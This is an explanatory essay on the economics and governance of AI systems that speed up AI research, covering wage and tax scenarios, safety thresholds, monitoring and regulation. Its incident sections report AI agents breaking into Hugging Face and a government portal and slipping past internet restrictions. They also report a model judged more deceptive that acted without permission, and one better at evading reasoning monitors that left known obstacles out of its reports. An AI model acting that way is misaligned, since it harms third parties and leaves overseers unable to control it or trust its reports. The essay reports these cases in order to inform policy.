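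Planners can use the payroll data to decide where to look for harm first. The unemployment data suggest that graduates are not facing a general crisis. Neither design can establish how much of the gap AI caused. Comparing otherwise similar firms that adopted AI at different times would be more informative.

### If coding tools spread but AI progress doesn't accelerate

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives the standard low estimate. It uses the formula

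productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu assumed that AI could help with about 20% of tasks and that using it would be profitable for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with early tools suggested savings of 27% on labour costs, or about 14.4% of total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade.

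Acemoglu's inputs now look cautious, at least for programming. But even if AI were profitable for every exposed task and saved twice as much as he assumed, the gain would be only 5.7% over ten years, or just under 0.6% a year. His formula can't produce explosive growth because it starts from a fixed list of tasks. He left out the possibility that AI would transform science, which he thought unlikely to matter much within ten years.

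In this case, programmers' wages depend on how much more software customers buy as it gets cheaper. If AI lets each programmer produce 30% more and customers buy 10% more software, firms need 15% fewer programmers. If customers buy 40% more, firms need 8% more programmers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found more software releases but no matching rise in downloads, which suggests that demand hasn't kept up with supply so far.

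The tax base would hardly change, since most income would still come from wages. The main danger would be too much investment in computing hardware. Chips lose much of their value within a few years, so a company that overbuilds can't simply wait for demand to catch up. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion lower than previously projected. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, though the AI Futures Project expected growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold. Income would become somewhat more concentrated if a few suppliers kept high profits, but the increase would be smaller if competition passed the savings on to customers.

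### If AI does most of the research and people direct it

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, ranks human tasks by complexity and assumes that advancing technology automates ever more complex ones. In their model, automation lowers wages by making more people compete for the remaining tasks, while investment in machines raises wages by making those tasks more valuable. Wages fall if automation outpaces investment, even while plenty of tasks still need people.

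If people still direct the research, those who are good at choosing goals and judging results would probably earn more, while those who do well-specified work would earn less. Junior employees do much of that work, and they learn to direct others by doing it. A firm that stops hiring them saves money now but may have too few experienced people in ten years. No single firm has much reason to prevent this, because the people it trains can leave for a competitor.

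The tax base would shift from wages to profits. Suppose a government takes 30% of wages and 15% of income from capital:

| Wages as a share of income | Tax revenue as a share of income | Extra income needed to keep revenue level |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24% | None |
| 50% | 22.5% | 7% |
| 20% | 18% | 33% |

A country that hosts successful AI companies could easily get the extra 7% from growth, but one that buys AI services from abroad might lose wage tax revenue while another government taxes most of the profits.

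Investing in chips would be less risky than in the slow case, because people would find more uses for better models and researchers would need to run more experiments. The companies with the best models would have a large advantage, especially if they kept those models to themselves, as Anthropic did with the unreleased models in METR's study.

### If research runs without people

Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse if there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be and machines reach it. Once a machine can do an hour's work for $8, employers have little reason to pay a person $20 for it, and the $8 will fall as machines get cheaper. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages can keep rising forever.

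Automating research wouldn't be enough to cause wages to collapse, since nurses and electricians would still have work until robots could replace them. Their pay might even rise at first. A shortage of chips would also protect wages for a while by keeping computing expensive. But if scarce resources such as land or minerals held back growth, wages would fall further.

The government might collect more tax. Suppose total income doubles from 100 to 200 while the share paid in wages falls from 60% to 20%. Wages fall from 60 to 40, income from capital rises from 40 to 160, and tax revenue at the rates above rises from 24 to 36. The country could afford to compensate everyone who lost out, but it would need a way to pay people who no longer earn much. Without one, nearly all the gains would go to the owners of chips, AI companies and land. Investment would be limited mainly by how fast the world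 could build factories and power stations.

Acemoglu and Korinek differ mainly in which tasks they assume machines will be able to do. Acemoglu's estimate is useful for budgeting if AI keeps roughly its present abilities, but it doesn't test that assumption. Korinek and Suh's model shows what could follow if machines keep taking over harder tasks, but it can't predict when they will. In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023), Korinek recommended planning for several scenarios: business as usual, AGI within 20 years and AGI within five. The five-year scenario ends in 2028, close to OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher.

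### What to do now and what to watch

Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also if it fails when nothing dramatic happens in 2027. Several measures pass both tests:

- Publish monthly figures on employment and pay by age and occupation, which cost little and would show a change early.
- Pay unemployment support without asking whether AI caused the job loss, since even economists with payroll records can't tell.
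- Help employers to pay for the training of beginners, which is worthwhile even if remote work is the main reason they hire fewer.
- Make owners of data centres pay for their own grid connections, so that the public doesn't bear the cost if demand disappoints.

Narrowing the gap between taxes on wages and taxes on capital also makes sense in all three cases, because a firm shouldn't replace a worker just to save tax. This change is more contentious, because higher taxes on capital can discourage useful investment.

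Replacing most wage taxes, or paying everyone a large income from taxes on capital, would be worthwhile only in the fast case. With ordinary growth, a universal payment worth 10% of national income would require tax rises or spending cuts of about that size. Preparing such a scheme is far cheaper than running it. If preparation costs 1 and saves 20 when research runs without people, it is worthwhile as long as the probability of that outcome is above 5%. A government could pass the law and build the payment system now, then start payments only if wages fall sharply as a share of income.

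A public investment fund that buys shares in AI and chip companies is a middle option. It would give the public part of the gains in the fast case and be an ordinary, risky investment otherwise. But share prices already reflect some expectation of success, so the fund could lose a lot in the slow case.

| Indicator | Only the tools spread | People direct automated research | Research runs without people |
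|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress | Near its old rate | About double, fairly steady | Rises with each new model |
| People's part in research | They plan and check most of the work | They set goals and approve results | Progress continues when they step back |
| Employment | Weak mainly for beginners in exposed jobs | Weak for experienced staff too | Weak across most office work |
| Wage taxes | Grow with the economy | Grow more slowly than the economy | Fall while the economy grows |

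In late 2026, the employment data fit the first case, but the pace of progress at Anthropic looks more like the second. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly causing the speedup. Ajeya Cotra reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in its study, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

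The disagreement may be a matter of timing, since companies use their models before customers do, and jobs change later still. The pace of AI progress is therefore the most useful early indicator, but also the hardest for a government to see. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration". A planner relying on published figures would have learned of the change months late, so a right to see the companies' internal measurements would be useful in all three cases.

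## 2023–2026: safety planning and the speed of institutions

Before a rule can change what an AI company does, a government has to notice a problem, agree on a response and give the company time to comply. The claim that AI-made AI would outrun institutions is that AI would change faster than governments can complete these steps. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. Oversight takes some time T, from the first sign of a change to a rule in force.
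2. The interval I between important changes in AI shrinks as AI does more of the research.
3. Once I is shorter than T, a rule written for one change takes effect after the next one has arrived.

If a rule takes T years to prepare and important changes come I years apart, T/I changes happen before the rule takes effect. If T and I are both two years, each rule takes effect just as the next change happens. If progress then becomes five times as fast and T stays the same, five changes happen before each rule takes effect.

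David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) described a dilemma in controlling new technologies. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say how it should change. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Legal scholars such as Gary Marchant later used the term "pacing problem" for the growing gap between fast-changing technologies and slow-changing law. Collingridge's dilemma also applies to technologies that develop slowly, such as cars, but faster development makes it worse because people have less time between learning what a technology does and coming to depend on it.

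The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that each change needs a new rule. A duty to tell the owner of a computer that an AI agent has broken into it doesn't need rewriting for every model. T can also be very short if people agree beforehand what will happen when a model reaches a certain level, and developers can lengthen I by slowing down. So the argument applies most strongly to rules that depend on technical details and that nobody starts writing until there is a problem.

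### How long things take

| Process | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from proposal to high-risk duties | April 2021 to December 2027 | 80 months |
| California's SB 53, from introduction to start | January 2025 to January 2026 | 12 months |
| Building the UK's hardest cyberattack test | Completed in 2026 | 5 months |
| Telling Australia that an OpenAI agent had entered a government portal | 18 June to 10 September 2026 | 12 weeks |
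| Change of leader on Epoch AI's capability index | Recent average | 7 weeks |
| OpenAI's first shutdown after its agents attacked Hugging Face | 13 to 20 July 2026 | 1 week |

In eighty months, the lead on Epoch AI's index could change hands about 50 times. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the EU, because a new leader is often only slightly better than the old one, and a company's duty to test a hiring system for bias doesn't depend on which laboratory is ahead. Other parts of the Act also started earlier. The original proposal had no duties for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, so lawmakers added some before passing the Act. Those duties began in August 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

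The Act's more serious gap for this subject is that it doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which is when AI would be building AI.

AISI, the UK's testing body, employs technical specialists and moves much faster than a legislature, but it also had trouble keeping up. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from the summer, had failed every time.

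The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards, so the result overstates what a customer could do to a well-run company. But it shows that a test can become useless in less time than it takes to build. AISI needs tests that can distinguish between the next two or three models, and it has to design them before it knows what those models can do.

### Thresholds for self-improvement

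AI companies have tried to shorten T by deciding on their responses in advance. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two for AI self-improvement:

| Level | Threshold | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
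| Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

OpenAI gives the step from its model o1 to o3 as an example of a generation. A step of that size would have to take about four weeks to meet the Critical threshold. The High threshold is meant as an early warning, so that safety research and security investment are well under way before a model reaches Critical.

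*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the Critical threshold comes too late, that OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has reached it, and that nobody can measure it. If "several months" means six, a fivefold speed-up would produce 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace before the sustained-speed test was met. The article puts the total at about three years. At the twofold speed in Anthropic's policy, six months would produce one year of progress. OpenAI also doesn't define a generation or say how to compare one release with another.

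The first objection is only partly right, because a superhuman research scientist would meet the threshold without any waiting period. But that makes the third objection more important, since OpenAI would need a convincing test for such a system. The second objection is sound. In OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked risk that no outside evaluator had assessed.

The article proposes that an independent body should order a halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months. That is about 330 working hours, far more than METR could measure reliably before November. If models can now complete tasks that take a working week, and that length doubles every 3.6 months, the halt would come around October 2027. Several forecasters expect superhuman AI researchers around then, so the threshold might give little warning.

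OpenAI has already handled one Critical rating, though for cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026 it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because of preliminary evidence that the model might reach that level. It confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and began to release the model two days later, 27 days after imposing the restrictions. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that only a small group of trusted testers would get the model's most powerful cyber abilities. The release is consistent with the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. It also suggests that a Critical rating for self-improvement might lead to a few weeks of restrictions and then a release.

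OpenAI can also change the thresholds. It was already rewriting the framework in August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, because its models were approaching or crossing levels that mostly dated from 2023. The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a competitor releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for the assessments in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

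Anthropic changed its safety policy in February 2026. The earlier version required stronger safeguards once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic had also pledged to pause development if adequate safeguards weren't ready. The new version relies more on published plans and regular risk reports. As Semafor and Transformer reported at the time, Anthropic dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

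The case for this change is that a pause by one company does little good if a less careful competitor takes the lead. But if several companies reason this way, none of them pauses. Risk reports are also only as useful as they are accurate, and METR found that Anthropic's August report understated how much the company's research had sped up.

### The first model rated High

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement. Astra was the first model with that rating that OpenAI had released to customers. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol didn't reach that level. Ten weeks earlier, when OpenAI announced its "research intern", it hadn't given GPT-6 Astra that rating. The standard for High is a mid-career engineer, who needs less direction than an intern.

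OpenAI based the rating on a set of evaluations for the High threshold, and ran others for information. It also reported results on its own version of Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 gives examples of such tests. In one, the model had to reproduce code changes that OpenAI employees had made. In another, it had to diagnose 20 real problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. These problems are closer to the High threshold than public coding benchmarks are, and models can't have seen the answers online, but outsiders can't check the questions or the scoring.

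No test measures the threshold itself, which is about how much a model helps a whole research organisation. An assistant who matched a researcher's productivity and needed no supervision would double that researcher's output. OpenAI's survey of what its staff would trade for coding agents implied a factor of about 1.7, which is reasonably close to double. The rating therefore looks plausible, but both numbers are rough.

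The framework asks for little more than strong security at this level, and OpenAI went further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the main safeguards for its leading models:

- Training takes place without live internet access, on virtual machines inside a network that OpenAI has cut off from the internet.
- Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out, which tests whether the barriers still hold.
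- Automatic monitors read a model's reasoning and actions whenever staff use it with tools.
- A model needs a new safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the monitoring needs about 20% more computing power. The computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year, so 20% is about six weeks of growth. The extra computing power is expensive, but a company could buy it without falling far behind.

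Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting that the model had reached High, but writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that he doesn't expect the safeguards to be enough "if it mattered most". In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Its scores on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, were similar to its predecessor's. Mowshowitz sees even similar scores as a step backward, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the problem harder as models improve.

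Mowshowitz's criticism is persuasive on monitoring. A laboratory that delegates research to thousands of agents depends on their reports and on automatic monitors. An agent that leaves an obstacle out of its report can make a failed experiment look promising. Mowshowitz accepts that, for now, monitors can catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they have access to both the agent's reasoning and its actions. The system card therefore shows only that one safeguard is getting weaker as models improve, not that the safeguards have failed.

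Mowshowitz's later review, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes the model as very good at hard problems and at pleasing AI graders, but poor at working out what a user wants. He calls this "a nightmare combination" as companies approach automated research. OpenAI also relies increasingly on AI to oversee training. Axios reports that other models played a significant role in overseeing the training of GPT-6 Astra, a first for OpenAI. If a model learns to satisfy an AI supervisor without doing what its developers want, it could pass that fault on to models it later helps train.

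A rating at release also comes late, because a model can do the most to speed up its developer's own research before release. OpenAI's staff had been using GPT-6.2 Astra before November. After release, competitors can buy the same help. Anthropic had limited its strongest model's ability to do frontier AI research, but OpenAI sells access to GPT-6.2 Astra for $20 a month.

### Incidents and pauses in 2026

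In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. That day, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, which it later restored with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

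This is good evidence that a developer can act quickly once it knows about a problem. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, who leads safety research at OpenAI, said blocked work would wait as long as it took to meet the new requirements. No government could have stopped the training within hours. But OpenAI took a week to find out what its agents had done, and the attack was over by then.

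The Australian case went much worse. An OpenAI agent entered a government portal on 18 June, and the government didn't hear about it for 84 days. Such a delay has little to do with how fast AI improves. The government could have acted sooner if OpenAI had told it sooner, and lawmakers can shorten such delays by law without predicting anything about future models.

A pause in work on one model also doesn't stop AI research. After the restrictions of 7 August, the computing power that OpenAI's reinforcement learning teams used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. OpenAI reports that use for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the teams' computing power, and that the total fell by only around 2%. The restrictions still served their purpose if the danger was specific to Astra-class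 models, but they would have been a poor way to slow AI development as a whole.

In September, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. Days later, it cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks after the cancellation.

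These decisions show that *I* depends partly on what companies choose to do. OpenAI gave up sales and time because of what it found, and other companies may do the same. But each pause followed an incident or a bad test result that OpenAI had noticed, and it decided when to resume. A fault that its tests didn't detect wouldn't have led to a pause.

### Reporting, auditing and slowing down

Governments can't respond to progress that they don't know about. OpenAI proposes that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper of October 2026, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues identify three things that nobody reports systematically: how much of the research AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, and how much of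 the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. They recommend policies that should work reasonably well whether progress is fast or slow. Reporting is one such policy, because it is a small burden if nothing dramatic happens.

If companies reported every three months and took one month to prepare each report, the newest figures would be between one and four months old. The length of task that AI can complete roughly doubles in four months. This delay is tolerable for planning but too long for emergencies, which need separate reporting deadlines.

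One objection is that companies would choose flattering or meaningless indicators, such as hours worked by agents. Another is that good indicators would help competitors, the reason Anthropic gave for redacting METR's evidence. Common definitions would help with the first problem and confidential reports to a regulator with the second, though the public would then have to trust the regulator.

Sarma and colleagues also warn that AI research agents have the same access as insiders to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who compromised an agent could subtly influence the systems it helps to build, and the fault might be as hard to find as the one Thompson hid in his compiler. Laboratories could reduce this risk by giving each agent access only to what its task requires, but researchers may resist because an agent that can read everything is more useful for finding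 the cause of an obscure bug.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and can see its models and data before release, would go further than reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for them in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* as the first of three steps, followed by coordination across the industry and then between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. METR had such access for its autumn study of Anthropic, and could correct the company's account but couldn't publish all its evidence. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to criticise it, so they would need a legal right to stay and to tell a regulator what they find.

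In 2025, Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional and now works at OpenAI, proposed instead that governments license private bodies to set standards and certify AI developers. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would gain some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. His case is largely about expertise and speed, since a private body can revise a technical standard much faster than a legislature can amend a law.

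The usual objection is that private bodies would compete for developers' business by being lenient, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Governments could revoke a lenient body's licence, but only if they noticed the leniency. Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse is also a weak incentive for a company that automates its research if its main risk comes from a model that no customer has used yet.

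American states have acted sooner than Congress. California's SB 53 took effect a year after it was introduced, although the governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. SB 53 is one of the few laws that apply to models before release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours.

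Neither deadline would necessarily have helped Australia. The laws define serious incidents narrowly, the reports go to state officials, and each deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident. Audit requirements, which the vetoed SB 1047 included, would let someone check whether a company follows its published plan. Opponents of state audit laws point out that few people are qualified to do this work and that companies could face different rules in every state. Both are real drawbacks, though states could reduce the second by accepting each other's audits.

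Slowing down would lengthen I directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that companies should scale up AI only as fast as their confidence in its safety allows. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that he favours continued development under stronger oversight, with coordinated slowdowns when necessary. He also expects that voluntary frameworks may have to become mandatory standards, with outside auditors, governments or international bodies involved.

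Defining what companies should slow down is difficult in practice. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that a limit on one class of models would mainly move the chips to other work. A limit on total computing power would avoid this, but it would also stop useful research, including work on safety. Competing companies can't easily check each other's compliance, and agreements among them may break competition law.

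The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, dealt with part of the last problem. Mowshowitz, in *AI #188*, notes that it gave the companies permission to meet and agree on safety standards and called on them to arrange for embedded evaluators. The companies also promised internal controls and outside auditors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. This is much faster than the EU AI Act, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Companies that write their own standards may also choose ones that suit them and are expensive for smaller competitors.

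Some opponents of faster development have gone to court. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) links to a report on a lawsuit by California nonprofits against five groups of AI developers. The nonprofits want to bar more capable systems and to stop AI from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems. A judge can order a temporary halt within weeks, which no legislature is likely to do. But the court would have to decide what counts as AI directing research, and AI companies disagree about how to describe the same facts. A ban on fully autonomous research might change nothing if a person approved each project in a few seconds.

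### Does slow adoption give institutions time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), doubt that institutions face an emergency. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products from them and getting people to use those products. Even if invention becomes very fast, the other two steps depend on how quickly organisations can change their habits, train staff and satisfy regulators. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. On this view, AI affects society only as fast as people adopt it, which leaves time to notice problems and respond.

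Recent evidence suggests that ordinary businesses are adopting AI slowly. In Mowshowitz's *AI #193*, Ball says he still occasionally meets companies among the 100 largest in the United States that don't use coding agents at all. In the same collection, the head of the logistics company Flexport recalls a large European firm that said it couldn't use AI because of German works councils. These are anecdotes, but they fit the small effects on employment so far. Rules on hiring, medical devices or professional training can therefore probably keep up with the uses they govern, even if laboratories release better models every few weeks.

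The argument that slow adoption gives institutions time to respond is much weaker when the change happens inside an AI laboratory. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends. It has no customers to persuade, it already has the computers and data, and its staff know how to use the tools. The remaining limits are on the research itself, such as scarce chips, long training runs and the agents' poor judgement on open-ended questions. These may slow the process a great deal, but outsiders can use the extra time to respond only if they know what is going on.

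AI can also harm people who haven't adopted it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested inside OpenAI, and Australia hadn't bought the agent that entered its portal. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making society more resilient, for example through better computer security, which would help against such attacks whoever starts them. But organisations also take time to replace old systems. Engadget reports that, in response to AISI's test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take such systems offline and to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

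Laws that apply only when a company releases a model would miss risks that arise before release. At least one company already takes a wider view in its own rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers severe risks from developing, storing and using its most advanced models, as well as from deploying them.
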